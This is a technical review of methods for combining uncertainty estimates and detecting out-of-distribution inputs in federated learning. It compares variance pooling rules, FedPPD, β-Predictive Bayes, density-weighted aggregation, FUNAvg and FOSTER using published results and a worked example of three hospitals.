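| Weighted sum | $\bar\mu$ | $\sum_k\omega_k^2\sigma_k^2$ | 1 and 1 |
| Linear pooling | $\bar\mu$ | $\sum_k\omega_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k\omega_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$ | 1 and 6 |
| Conflation | $\dfrac{\sum_k\mu_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_k1/\sigma_k^2}$ | $\dfrac{1}{\sum_k1/\sigma_k^2}$ | 2 and 0.75 |

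Naive averaging applies FedAvg to the variances as it does to other parameters. The weighted sum gives the variance of the average of independent draws, one from each client. Linear pooling gives the variance of a draw from one client picked at random, so by the law of total variance it includes the differences between the clients' means. Conflation multiplies the clients' densities and rescales the result, which gives more influence to clients with small variances. It makes sense if the clients are independent sources of evidence about the same number.

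A fifth rule, weighted conflation, adds the shares $\omega_k$ to the conflation formula and reduces to plain conflation when the shares are equal. Fischer and colleagues weighted clients by dataset size, and all clients had equal amounts of data, so the two rules were identical. Their accuracies still differed by up to about half a percentage point, so differences of that size between other rules mean little.

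| Rule | Identical, one pass | Dirichlet 0.5, one pass | Two classes, one pass | Identical, five passes | Dirichlet 0.5, five passes | Two classes, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive averaging | 81.67% | 74.77% | 43.04% | 88.76% | 85.26% | 56.36% |
| Weighted sum | 87.41% | 83.74% | 53.52% | 88.37% | 84.53% | 56.96% |
| Linear pooling | 77.21% | 67.67% | 35.50% | 88.05% | 83.59% | 55.41% |
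| Conflation | 87.42% | 83.18% | 53.09% | 88.16% | 84.86% | 52.47% |

With one local pass, linear pooling was the least accurate rule in every division, although it is the only one that keeps the disagreement between clients. Its epistemic uncertainty was also worse at identifying errors than that of the weighted sum or conflation. This is surprising because leaving out the disagreement between clients makes an averaged uncertainty score too small.

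### Why keeping the disagreement did not help

Fischer and colleagues noticed that the weighted sum and both kinds of conflation behaved alike, as did naive averaging and linear pooling. The formulas suggest that this is because of how the rules combine variances. Suppose ten equal clients all report variance $\sigma^2$ for a weight. The weighted sum and conflation reduce it to $\sigma^2/10$. Naive averaging leaves it at $\sigma^2$, and linear pooling raises it if the means differ. The server repeats this every round, so under the weighted sum and conflation the variance will keep shrinking unless local training restores it.

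Loomis tested inverse-variance weighting, which has the same formula as conflation. At Dirichlet 0.5 with one local pass, the variance of the network's predictions was about $10^{-11}$ and its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 0.089 and 74.2% under naive averaging. With inverse-variance weighting, the network had almost no randomness left in its weights, so it was practically an ordinary network. If the same happened in the later study, conflation and the weighted sum did well because they removed noise, and their results are weak evidence of whether they combined the clients' uncertainty correctly.

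A variance this small can still put images in a useful order. When weights vary only slightly, the variance of a class probability is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_c)\approx\sum_i\sigma_i^2\Big(\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the mean of weight $i$. The score then measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the weights. Sensitivity tends to be high near a boundary between classes, where many errors occur, which would explain why this group did well on the retained-data test. An OOD image that the network confidently assigns to one class may lie far from any boundary and get a low score.

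Linear pooling has the opposite problem, since it adds variance to the weights without regard to the input. In a linear layer, adding $d$ to every weight's variance raises the output variance by $d\sum_ix_i^2$. This increase is $8d$ for an ordinary pneumonia with two features of strength 2, but only $2d$ for a collapsed lung with two features of strength 1. It depends on how strong the features are, not on whether any hospital has seen the condition. Like FedBE's Gaussian, linear pooling can also show disagreement when the clients' outputs agree.

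Uncertainty estimates are useful only if the sampled networks agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Adding independent noise to each weight interferes with both the agreement and the disagreement. Under linear pooling, the noise also affects training, because every client starts the next round with a noisier network than the one it sent.

### More local training, and a trained starting point

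Five local passes almost removed the accuracy gap between the rules. Linear pooling gained about 11 percentage points on identical data and 20 with two classes per client, while the weighted sum gained 1 and 3. More steps between averages may have given the clients time to reduce the noise the server had added.

The longer rounds also increased total training from 400 local passes to 1,000. After round 50, the learning rate fell every round, apparently by 4% each time. At that pace it would reach 1% of its initial value by about round 163, whether clients made one pass per round or five. Naive averaging and linear pooling learned more slowly, so with one pass per round the learning rate may have become too small for useful training before they converged, which could partly explain their poor results.

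Similar accuracy did not mean equally good probabilities. Negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class, is lower for better probabilities. With five passes it was:

| Method | Identical | Dirichlet 0.5 | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.264 | 0.357 | 1.58 |
| Naive averaging | 0.334 | 0.439 | 1.55 |
| Linear pooling | 0.358 | 0.478 | 1.60 |
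| Weighted sum | 0.446 | 0.585 | 1.36 |
| Conflation | 0.444 | 0.586 | 1.39 |

On identical and moderately skewed data, the rules that keep more variance gave better probabilities at about the same accuracy, and dropout gave the best probabilities. With two classes per client, the rules that keep less variance gave better probabilities. Naive averaging and linear pooling still lacked a useful epistemic score, apparently in this two-class split. Extra local training therefore improved the mean predictions much more than the disagreement signal.

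Fischer and colleagues also tried giving more influence to clients whose weight distributions were close to another client's or to the previous global model, but judged the results inconclusive. Replacing the fixed prior with the latest global model after each round was clearly harmful, lowering accuracy on identical data to between 42% and 46%.

Their last experiment had the server train the global model first, on 10% of CIFAR-10. The clients then trained for 400 passes, and the server combined them once. It used either the weighted sum or distributed weight consolidation, which corrects conflation for the clients' common starting point:

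$$\frac1{\sigma^2}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{\sigma_k^2}-\frac{K-1}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance in the initial global model. Each client's distribution incorporates that model, so multiplying the $K$ client distributions would count it $K$ times. The correction removes the extra copies. Without pre-training, this rule performed very badly.

Pre-training greatly improved accuracy and negative log-likelihood when each client had two classes, and the entropy, aleatoric and epistemic scores all identified errors well. On identical and Dirichlet data, the pre-trained models did worse than those from the repeated rounds. Pre-training gives every client a model that has already seen all ten classes, which may matter more than the pooling rule. It also requires the server to have labelled examples of every class, which hospitals that cannot share images may be unable to provide.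 The experiment did not include dropout, so it is unclear whether pre-training would make dropout variance useful too.

Starting from trained weights does not always remedy skew. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) found that transfer-learning models, which reuse networks trained on another task, were less accurate than a simple convolutional network under extreme skew. Fischer and colleagues' server, by contrast, pre-trained on the same kind of images the clients held.

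### Distilling each client's predictions

The difficulties with weight distributions have led other researchers to work with predictions. Bhatt, Gupta and Rai (2023), in *Federated Learning with Uncertainty via Distilled Predictive Distributions*, propose FedPPD, in which each client compresses many sampled networks into one before uploading. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains with random noise added to its gradient steps, so that the successive weights $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(m)}$ approximate samples from the distribution of weights that fit its data. These networks are the teachers.
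2. The client trains a larger network, the student, to reproduce the teachers' average prediction on slightly altered copies of its own images.
3. It sends the server the student and the most probable teacher.
4. The server averages the students' weights and, separately, the teachers' weights, and returns both.

For one unlabelled image, the student with predictions $S(c)$ minimises

$$-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_cp_i(c)\log S(c)=-\sum_c\bar p(c)\log S(c),$$

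where $p_i(c)$ is the prediction of teacher $i$. The minimum is at $S=\bar p$. A perfect student therefore preserves the teachers' predictive entropy but not their mutual information. In return, prediction takes one pass instead of $m$.

FedPPD combines predictions only within each client, because the server still averages weights. A second version, FedPPD+Distill, also combines predictions across clients. The server runs FedBE's sampling and distillation once for the students and once for the teachers.

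Bhatt and colleagues tested both versions with ten clients. On CIFAR-10, each client had about 2,000 images, mostly from at most two classes. On CIFAR-100, each client's images came mostly from at most 20 classes. They divided FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, by writer. They used house numbers as the OOD images for the two CIFAR datasets and Japanese characters for FEMNIST, and scored each image by its predictive entropy.

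| Method | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-10 AUROC, errors | CIFAR-10 AUROC, OOD | CIFAR-100 AUROC, OOD | FEMNIST AUROC, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.169 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.957 |
| Federated SWAG | 0.167 | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.704 | 0.956 |
| FedBE | 0.193 | 0.753 | 0.728 | 0.669 | 0.966 |
| FedPPD | 0.043 | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.983 |
| FedPPD+Distill | 0.108 | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.949 |

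Bhatt and colleagues write that FedPPD and its variant consistently improve OOD detection, but each scores below FedAvg in at least one comparison. On CIFAR-10, FedPPD had by far the lowest calibration error and detected errors better than FedAvg, yet it had the lowest OOD score of the five methods. This is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about OOD inputs from the retained-data curves.

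FedPPD+Distill gave a clear gain on both CIFAR datasets but was the weakest method on FEMNIST. Neither of the methods it combines achieved that gain alone, since FedBE distils only at the server and FedPPD only at the clients. The reported variation comes from drawing five test samples, so it does not show how much the scores would change if the networks were retrained.

The table also includes results for federated SWAG under skew. Its OOD scores were within 0.001 of FedAvg's on every dataset, so these results do not support DLR's advice to use SWAG for heterogeneous data.

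### Between averaging and multiplying predictions

If a server has every client's predictions, it can multiply them instead of averaging. Hasan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust One Round Federated Learning with Predictive Space Bayesian Inference*, derive the product rule from Bayes' theorem. They assume that the clients' datasets are independent, both overall and once the input $x$ and its label $y$ are given. With $D_k$ for client $k$'s data and $D$ for all the data, this yields

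$$p(y\mid x,D)=p(y\mid x)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(y\mid x,D_k)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

The prior $p(y\mid x)$ is the prediction before any training. A client whose data are uninformative about an image should still predict the prior, so its factor is 1 and it has no effect. We would want the general hospital to behave this way when the image shows a tumour.

*Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space*, a later paper from the same group, proves that the product and the average fail in opposite situations. For example, suppose the prior over the three diseases is uniform and the hospitals have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A hospital that recognises a tumour gives it a probability of 80% and each other disease 10%, while a hospital that does not recognise it gives each disease one third.

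| Hospitals that recognise the image | Tumour probability, average | Tumour probability, product |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 80% | 99.6% |
| Only the cancer centre | 38% | 80% |
| None | 33% | 33% |

The product is overconfident when all three hospitals have learned the same thing, because it counts that knowledge three times, while the average dilutes knowledge that only one hospital has. The choice of rule would have a large effect on OOD detection. In the second row, the tumour has a predictive entropy of 1.094 under the average and 0.639 under the product, while an image that no hospital recognises scores 1.099 under both, so only the product separates the two clearly.

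This advantage depends on uninformed clients returning to the prior. The paper acknowledges that neural classifiers may not do so, and label skew makes them less likely to. The general hospital has no tumours among its training labels, so its network would learn to give that answer almost no probability. If the general hospital and the clinic each assign 1% to tumour and split the rest evenly, the product gives the correct answer, tumour, only 0.16%, even with the cancer centre at 80%.

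The proposed remedy, β-Predictive Bayes, interpolates between the two rules:

$$\log p_\beta=\beta\log p_{\text{product}}+(1-\beta)\log p_{\text{average}}+\text{constant}.$$

This is the average at β = 0 and the product at β = 1. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each client samples several networks and uploads them once. The server chooses the β that minimises negative log-likelihood on its own labelled images, then distils the ensemble into a single network.

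*Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space* tested its method with five clients on five image datasets. The method's negative log-likelihood stayed largely stable as skew increased, while most other methods' rose. Under the strongest skew, it also had a lower calibration error than the plain average. Even then, a tenth of each client's data came from an even mix of all classes, so every client had examples of every class.

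The regression experiments cast some doubt on the theory. The researchers made the clients differ by sorting each dataset by a feature, such as the date, before dividing it. The product should do well on such data, but it had a higher negative log-likelihood than the average on all five datasets. On air quality, for example, the values were 10.17 for the product, 9.45 for the average and 7.05 for the blend. The clients' data probably overlapped more than the proofs assume, or their networks did not return to the prior where the clients had no data.

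The server also has to use the same β for every image. In the three-hospital example, pneumonia images need something close to the average, because two of the hospitals' models were trained on pneumonia, while tumour images need something close to the product. The server fits β to labelled images of known classes, which made up 20% of the original training data in the experiments, so unfamiliar inputs have no effect on the fit. The paper measures calibration and likelihood but not OOD detection.

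## Weighting clients by what they know

A server can replace the plain mean with a weighted one, instead of blending it with the product, so that better-informed clients have more influence. A per-client weight, $w_k$, is the same for every input. A weight that also depends on the input, $w_k(x)$, can give the cancer centre most of the influence on a tumour and almost none on a pneumonia.

FedAvg merges the clients' parameters before any test image arrives, so each client's weight $w_k$ is the same for every image. A server that combines the clients' predictions can use a weight $w_k(x)$ that depends on the image $x$, but it needs a prediction from every client for each image.

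### Weighting by density

Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, propose weights per client and input for federated distillation, in which clients exchange predictions on shared, unlabelled public data instead of model parameters. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains on its own labelled data.
2. It runs its network on the public data. It also fits a density model to the logits that the network gives for the client's own data.
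3. It sends the predictions and the density model to the server.
4. For each public example, the server combines the clients' predictions into one list of class probabilities.
5. The clients train on the public examples, with these probabilities as labels.

The density model is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class the client holds. Let $z_k(x)$ be the logits of client $k$'s network, $C_k$ its classes, and $\mu_{k,c}$ and $\sigma_{k,c}^2$ the mean and variance of its logits for class $c$. Then

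$$p(x\mid k)=\frac1{|C_k|}\sum_{c\in C_k}\mathcal N\big(z_k(x);\,\mu_{k,c},\,\sigma_{k,c}^2\big),\qquad w_k(x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)^{\tau}}{\sum_jp(x\mid j)^{\tau}}.$$

The density is low if the client's network responds to $x$ in a way that is unusual for its own data, and the client then gets little weight. The exponent $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. At $\tau=0$ the result is the plain mean, and a very large $\tau$ selects the client with the highest density. Kovalchuk and colleagues found that $\tau=1$ often gave nearly all the weight to a few clients, especially in early rounds, and they suspect that overfitted networks were the cause. Their smoothed version uses $\tau=0.25$. If one client's density is 10,000 times another's, it gets 10,000 times the weight at $\tau=1$ but only ten times at $\tau=0.25$.

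At $\tau=1$, Bayes' theorem makes $w_k(x)$ the probability that $x$ came from client $k$, provided that all clients are equally likely sources and all the densities describe the same quantity. The second condition fails because each client measures the logits of its own network. If one network's logits for ten classes all double and the client refits its density model, the network still ranks the classes in the same order, but the client's density falls by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ on every input. Its weight relative to the other clients falls by the same factor at $\tau=1$, and by a factor of 5.7 at $\tau=0.25$. Smoothing may therefore help partly because it limits the effect of arbitrary differences in scale.

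The paper is inconsistent about which data the clients use to fit the density model. In the main text, they use a fifth of their data, held out from training, but in the appendix they use augmented training data. The choice matters because an overfitted network can give more extreme logits on images it has trained on, which would make new images of the same classes look atypical.

### What the weights gain and lose

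Kovalchuk and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of the combined labels. Let $p^*(x)$ be the prediction of the best shared model and $p_{\text{agg}}(x)$ the weighted mean of the clients' predictions. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|p_{\text{agg}}(x)-p^*(x)\big\|^2\le B_w^2+\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)\chi\big),\qquad \chi=\mathbb E_x\sum_kw_k(x)^2 .$$

The first term, $B_w^2$, is the squared bias, the systematic error that remains in the weighted mean. It is large when many clients are wrong about an input in ways that do not cancel. In the second term, $\sigma^2$ bounds the random error of each client and $\rho$ bounds the correlation between the errors of different clients. The quantity $\chi$ measures how concentrated the weights are, and with $K$ clients it ranges from $1/K$ for the plain mean to 1 when one client has all the weight.

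Suppose 20 clients hold two of ten classes each, and $\rho=0.2$. Each class then has four informed clients on average. The second term is $0.24\sigma^2$ for the plain mean, $0.40\sigma^2$ if the four informed clients share the weight equally, and $\sigma^2$ if one client gets all the weight. Giving the weight to the four informed clients therefore lowers the bound only if it reduces the squared bias by more than $0.16\sigma^2$. That is likely under strong skew, when the other 16 clients have never seen the class. When nearly every client holds nearly every class, there is little bias to remove, and the plain mean should do better.

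The experiments had 20 clients and varied the number of classes per client. Two of the datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The third was Yahoo Answers, in which a small language model sorts questions into ten topics. The figures are test accuracies over all classes, averaged over the clients' models and three runs:

| Dataset and classes per client | Plain mean | Density weights, τ = 1 | Density weights, τ = 0.25 |
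|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 | 21.7% | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 of 10 | 65.3% | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 of 10 | 75.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Yahoo Answers, 2 of 10 | 49.6% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Yahoo Answers, 9 of 10 | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 of 100 | 52.7% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 of 100 | 66.8% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 90 of 100 | 69.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

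With two classes per client, density weights nearly doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10 and added about 7 percentage points on Yahoo Answers. On CIFAR-100, the plain mean was better than both versions once clients held 50 or more classes, although Kovalchuk and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods match it when skew is low. At 90 classes, the plain mean led the smoothed version by 1.1 points, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 for both. The bound predicts this loss, which a fixed $\tau$ cannot avoid.

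The method also needs public data that cover all the classes. On Yahoo Answers, with three classes per client, increasing the public set from 500 to 2,000 questions raised accuracy by about 17 points. Kovalchuk and colleagues acknowledge that such data may not exist in medicine. The three hospitals, for example, would need a shared collection of unlabelled chest X-rays that included tumours.

### When no client knows the input

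These experiments test whether weighting produces better labels for training. All the public examples belonged to known classes, so the results do not show what happens when an input is unfamiliar to every client. The formula for the weights suggests a problem with such inputs, because the weights always add up to 1 and do not change if every client's density falls by the same factor.

Suppose the three hospitals have the following densities for two X-rays, with $\tau=1$. For both images, the networks at the general hospital and the clinic split their probability between pneumonia and tuberculosis, and the cancer centre's network puts all of its probability on a tumour.

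| X-ray | Densities (general hospital, clinic, cancer centre) | Weights | Entropy of the plain mean | Entropy of the weighted mean | Sum of densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1%, 1%, 98% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.00098 | 1%, 1%, 98% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Weighting gives the right answer for the tumour. It also turns the collapsed lung into a confident "tumour", because the cancer centre is the least unsuitable of three unsuitable clients. Neither entropy separates the images, but the sum of the densities does, by a factor of 1,000. A server that uses density weights should therefore keep the absolute densities as well, for example as the score

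$$s(x)=-\log\sum_k\pi_k\,p(x\mid k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is a fixed share for each client. The server then has a simple density detector, of a kind that clients can also fit jointly for the whole federation.

Because the densities depend on the scale of each network's logits, a client with unusually small logits could dominate the sum. Each client could instead report a rank, such as the share of its own held-out images with a lower density, which stays the same if all its logits are doubled. Neither densities nor ranks can help if a network gives a collapsed lung the same logits as an ordinary pneumonia, since the density model uses only the logits.

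If uninformed networks remain undecided, weighting improves detection even without the absolute densities. In the example of five clients with two classes each, giving all the weight to the informed client lowers the known input's predictive entropy from 2.16 to 0. The unknown input's entropy stays between 0.69 and 2.30 for any choice of weights. The gap between the two entropies is therefore at least 0.69, compared with 0.14 for the plain mean.

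### Uncertainty as a sign of an unlabelled organ

In medical image segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an organ or to the background, uncertainty can mark something that a client has not learned to label. Hospitals often label only the organs they study, so a liver may be "liver" in one dataset and "background" in another. *FUNAvg* (Tölle, Navarro et al., 2024) trains a shared network body across such datasets and gives each client its own head for its own labels. To segment a new scan, it runs all the heads with Monte Carlo dropout and averages each organ's probability over the clients that labelled it.

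They noticed that the uncertainty maps showed organs that a head had never been trained to label. For example, a head trained on scans of the cervix region was uncertain in the shape of the organs in an abdominal scan, though it could name none of them. Tölle and colleagues read this uncertainty, $u$, as the probability that something is present, and reduce the background probability accordingly:

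$$\bar p_{\text{background}}\leftarrow(1-u)\,\bar p_{\text{background}}.$$

If a pixel has probabilities of 0.5 for background, 0.4 for spleen and 0.1 for liver, and $u=0.3$, the background probability falls to 0.35 and the pixel is labelled spleen. The correction differs from pixel to pixel, so FUNAvg does not assign each client a single weight.

The eight training datasets contained 2,413 three-dimensional scans and 12 classes. FUNAvg had an average Dice score of 84.77, where 100 means that the predicted and true outlines coincide. This was about the same as the score of separate models, each trained and tested on one dataset (84.79), and higher than that of a model trained on pooled data (81.74). The gain was largest for organs that few clients had labelled. The same correction lowered the pooled model's score to 79.40, and Tölle and colleagues suggest that the model's poorer calibration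 may be the reason.

The organs that appeared in the uncertainty maps were unfamiliar to one head, but other clients had labelled them and the shared body had learned from those clients. We can't infer from this that a structure no client had labelled would also appear. If it did, the correction could hide it by labelling it as a known organ. For example, a pixel in a growth that no dataset labels might have probabilities of 0.6 for background, 0.25 for spleen and 0.15 for liver, with $u=0.7$. The correction lowers background to 0.18, below the value for spleen, so the pixel is labelled spleen. A hospital that wanted a warning of such growths would have to keep the uncertainty map alongside the final segmentation.

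### Mean or minimum uncertainty

The server can combine the clients' uncertainty scores instead of weighting their predictions. The mean score is high when clients are uncertain on average. The minimum is high only when every client is uncertain. This seems closer to the definition of an OOD input, because an image that even one client recognises should count as in-distribution.

In the example of five clients with two classes each, undecided networks have an entropy of 0.69 and informed ones have an entropy of 0. The mean entropy is 0.55 for a known input and 0.69 for an unknown one, while the minimum is 0 for the known input and 0.69 for the unknown one, a gap five times as wide. The narrower gap makes the mean more sensitive to small differences between inputs. If all five networks lean slightly towards one class on the unknown input and have an entropy of 0.50, the mean falls to 0.50,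 below the known input's 0.55, and ranks the two inputs wrongly. The minimum also falls to 0.50 but stays above the known input's 0, so it still ranks them correctly.

However, a single overconfident client can make the minimum unreliable. Suppose each class still belongs to one client, and each uninformed network has a 10% chance of being fully confident on any image, independently of the others, and is otherwise undecided.

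| Number of clients | AUROC of the mean | AUROC of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

These figures are calculated from the assumed error rate, not measured. With 20 clients, there is an 88% chance that at least one network is confident about an unknown input, in which case the minimum is 0, the same as for a known input. Adding clients makes both scores worse, but the minimum worsens faster.

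If at least two clients hold each class, the server can use the second-lowest score instead. An unknown input is then missed only if at least two networks are overconfident about it. With five clients and the same error rate, the probability of this is 8%, compared with 41% for at least one overconfident network. The second-lowest score fails for classes that only one client holds, because it discards the only informed prediction.

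In the three-hospital example, the minimum entropy is useless from the start. The cancer centre's network has learned only one class, so its entropy, and therefore the minimum over the three hospitals, is about 0 on every X-ray, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. A density score avoids this particular failure because some logits can still be atypical for a network with one class.

### One weight for each client

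A client that is always certain is also a problem for methods that treat low entropy as a sign of a good client. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) tests such a method on a screening task in which a network decides whether an infant is making fidgety movements. Their absence at a few months of age is a strong predictor of cerebral palsy. After local training, each client runs Monte Carlo dropout on its own validation data and reports the mean predictive entropy $H_k$. The server then averages the clients' parameters with weights

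$$w_k\propto\frac{n_k}{H_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second version also uses the validation loss $L_k$, with $w_k\propto n_k/\big(1+0.25(L_k+H_k)\big)$.

The data were 1,346 five-second recordings of body positions from 36 infants. They were divided among three clients, with all of an infant's recordings going to the same client. The ratios in the table give the clients' shares of the infants. Accuracy is the average of three training runs.

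| Training shares; test shares | No federation | FedAvg | Entropy weights | Entropy and loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1; 2:1:1 | 78.2% | 85.3% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| 2:1:1; 2:1:1 | 78.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| 2:1:1; 1:1:2 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 85.5% |

The largest gain over FedAvg was 1.1 percentage points, or about 14 recordings. In two of the three divisions, one of the two versions did worse than FedAvg. With 36 infants, a difference this size could easily arise by chance, and the study calls the gains modest.

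The study's own uncertainty figures also cast doubt on its assumption. In every division, models trained without federation had the lowest mean uncertainty of the four methods on test recordings (0.083 against 0.094 for FedAvg in the first), although they were the least accurate by about 7 points or more. Their median uncertainty was the highest, so the typical recording did show the expected pattern. But the weighting rule uses the mean, and a server that compared methods this way would have selected the least accurate models. The study acknowledges that a model with low entropy may be overconfident and wrong under distribution shift, but it did not test OOD detection.

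Label skew makes the problem more serious. Suppose the general hospital and the clinic each have a mean validation entropy of 0.30, and the cancer centre, whose validation images are all tumours, has 0.01. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the weights are proportional to 20,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The cancer centre's share rises from 10% under FedAvg to 77%, although its network classifies every image as a tumour. Adding the validation loss would not reveal this failure, because that loss is also close to 0 on tumour images. If each hospital's loss equals its entropy, the second version raises the cancer centre's share only to 11%, but it then hardly differs from FedAvg.

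Larger experiments also suggest that client weights matter little. In *Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give more weight to clients that are confident about their own data and make each client train harder on the examples its network is least confident about. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and Dirichlet α = 0.1, client weights alone raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.5%, while accuracy over the last 50 rounds had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Emphasising difficult examples without client weights raised accuracy to 82.7%, and the two together gave 84.4%. Varying the influence of client confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the final accuracy by less than 1 point. The method uses OOD scores only to guide training, and Ling and colleagues measure accuracy but not how well the method detects OOD data.

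### Supplying what a client lacks

Weighting can reduce a client's influence, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the client's data. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (Tang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) fills those gaps and keeps FedAvg's usual weighting by dataset size. Its networks predict the solutions of physical equations, such as the flow of heat under a given source, and each client has a different family of sources. Clients first train alone, then exchange their models and inputs. Each client uses the others' models to label the others' inputs and adds the results to its training data. For the heat equation, this reduced the relative error on the worst client's test data from 0.432 to 0.081. Redistributing the original data evenly among the clients gave an error of 0.070.

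A second network then learns how far noisy observations scatter around the prediction. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the federated uncertainty bands closely followed the true noise and were only slightly wider than those from pooled training. This is partly by design, since the method sets the overall width of the bands from the gap between predictions and observations. That gap includes the model's own errors, so a less accurate model would produce wider bands. The bands describe noise in the data, so there is no reason to expect them to widen on an input that no client has seen. The method would also create a privacy problem for hospitals, because Tang and colleagues protect the solutions but share the inputs, which for a hospital would be the X-rays.

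## Detectors built for federated training

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout derive uncertainty scores from the clients' trained classifiers. A federation can also train a separate component to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The survey *Federated Learning with New Knowledge* (2024) lists several early designs, including some in which the clients jointly train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Later detectors use the features that the classifier's head turns into class scores.

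### Other clients' classes as artificial unknowns

A classifier can learn to be uncertain about unfamiliar images if its training includes some, but real examples are costly to collect. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing*, noticed that under label skew, the classes a client lacks can serve as a substitute. The cancer centre's tumour images could serve as unfamiliar examples for the general hospital. In a preliminary test, Yu and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and used images from the other five as examples of unknowns. Histograms showed that this network separated photographs of textures from ordinary images better than a normally trained one.

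Hospitals can't exchange the images themselves, so the proposed method, FOSTER, has the server send out a generator of artificial features:

1. The clients train a shared feature extractor. Each also trains its own head, which covers only the classes it holds.
2. The server averages the clients' models and uses the resulting global head to train the generator.
3. Each client downloads the generator and produces feature vectors for the classes it lacks.
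4. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class and keeps only those with low but not negligible density, because they are more varied.
5. It trains on its own images and the vectors it has kept.

The generator $G_w$ turns a class label $y$ and random noise $\epsilon$ into a feature vector. With $H_y(z)$ for the probability that the global head gives to class $y$, its loss is

$$J(w)=\mathbb E_{y,\epsilon}\big[-\log H_y\big(G_w(y,\epsilon)\big)\big].$$

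This loss is low for vectors that the global head confidently classifies as tumours, whether or not they resemble the features of real tumours. For example, in a linear head without bias terms, doubling a vector doubles the gaps between its logits, which increases confidence.

Let $D_k$ be client $k$'s own examples, $V_k$ the vectors it kept and $\lambda$ the weight of the extra term. The client minimises

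$$\frac1{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{|V_k|}\sum_{v\in V_k}\ell_{\text{OE}}(v),\qquad \ell_{\text{OE}}(v)=\log\sum_{i=1}^{c}e^{h_i(v)}-\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}h_i(v).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and $h_1,\dots,h_c$ are the client's logits. The formula for $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ comes from Outlier Exposure, an earlier method for pooled data that Yu and colleagues follow. Their printed version has different signs and is probably a misprint, because it would fall without limit as all the logits rose together. The loss $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ is lowest when the logits are equal. With two classes, it is 0.69 for logits of 0 and 0, and 1.13 for logits of 2 and 0. The general hospital's model therefore learns to divide its probability evenly between pneumonia and tuberculosis when it receives tumour features.

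At test time, FOSTER treats a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the most likely class, as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This cannot work at the cancer centre, whose one-class head always assigns its only class a probability of 1. The experiments did not cover this case, since every client had at least three classes.

Yu and colleagues compared FOSTER with FedAvg using personal heads and three standard scores. Besides MSP, these were the energy score, $-\log\sum_ie^{h_i}$, and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before taking the maximum probability. They also tested VOS, which makes artificial unknowns from the outer regions of a client's own features. With 100 clients and CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were:

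| Classes per client | Accuracy with standard training | MSP | Energy | ODIN | VOS | FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.3% | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 89.8% | 0.878 | 0.774 | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.908 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.764 | 0.887 |

FOSTER was best at every level of skew, but it led ODIN by only 0.015 to 0.029. As skew increased, AUROC fell steadily for Energy and VOS but not for FOSTER or MSP. Each client was tested only on its own classes, and accuracy rose with skew because choosing among three classes is easier than choosing among ten. Yu and colleagues suggest that VOS fails because a single client has too few images to show where the outer regions lie.

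FOSTER needs the filter in step 4 to outperform MSP alone. On CIFAR-10, with three classes per client, its AUROC was 0.909 with the filter and 0.865 without it, compared with 0.883 for MSP. FOSTER gained little over MSP when the clients had feature shift as well as label skew. On DomainNet, whose images range from photographs to sketches, it scored 0.696 and MSP scored 0.687.

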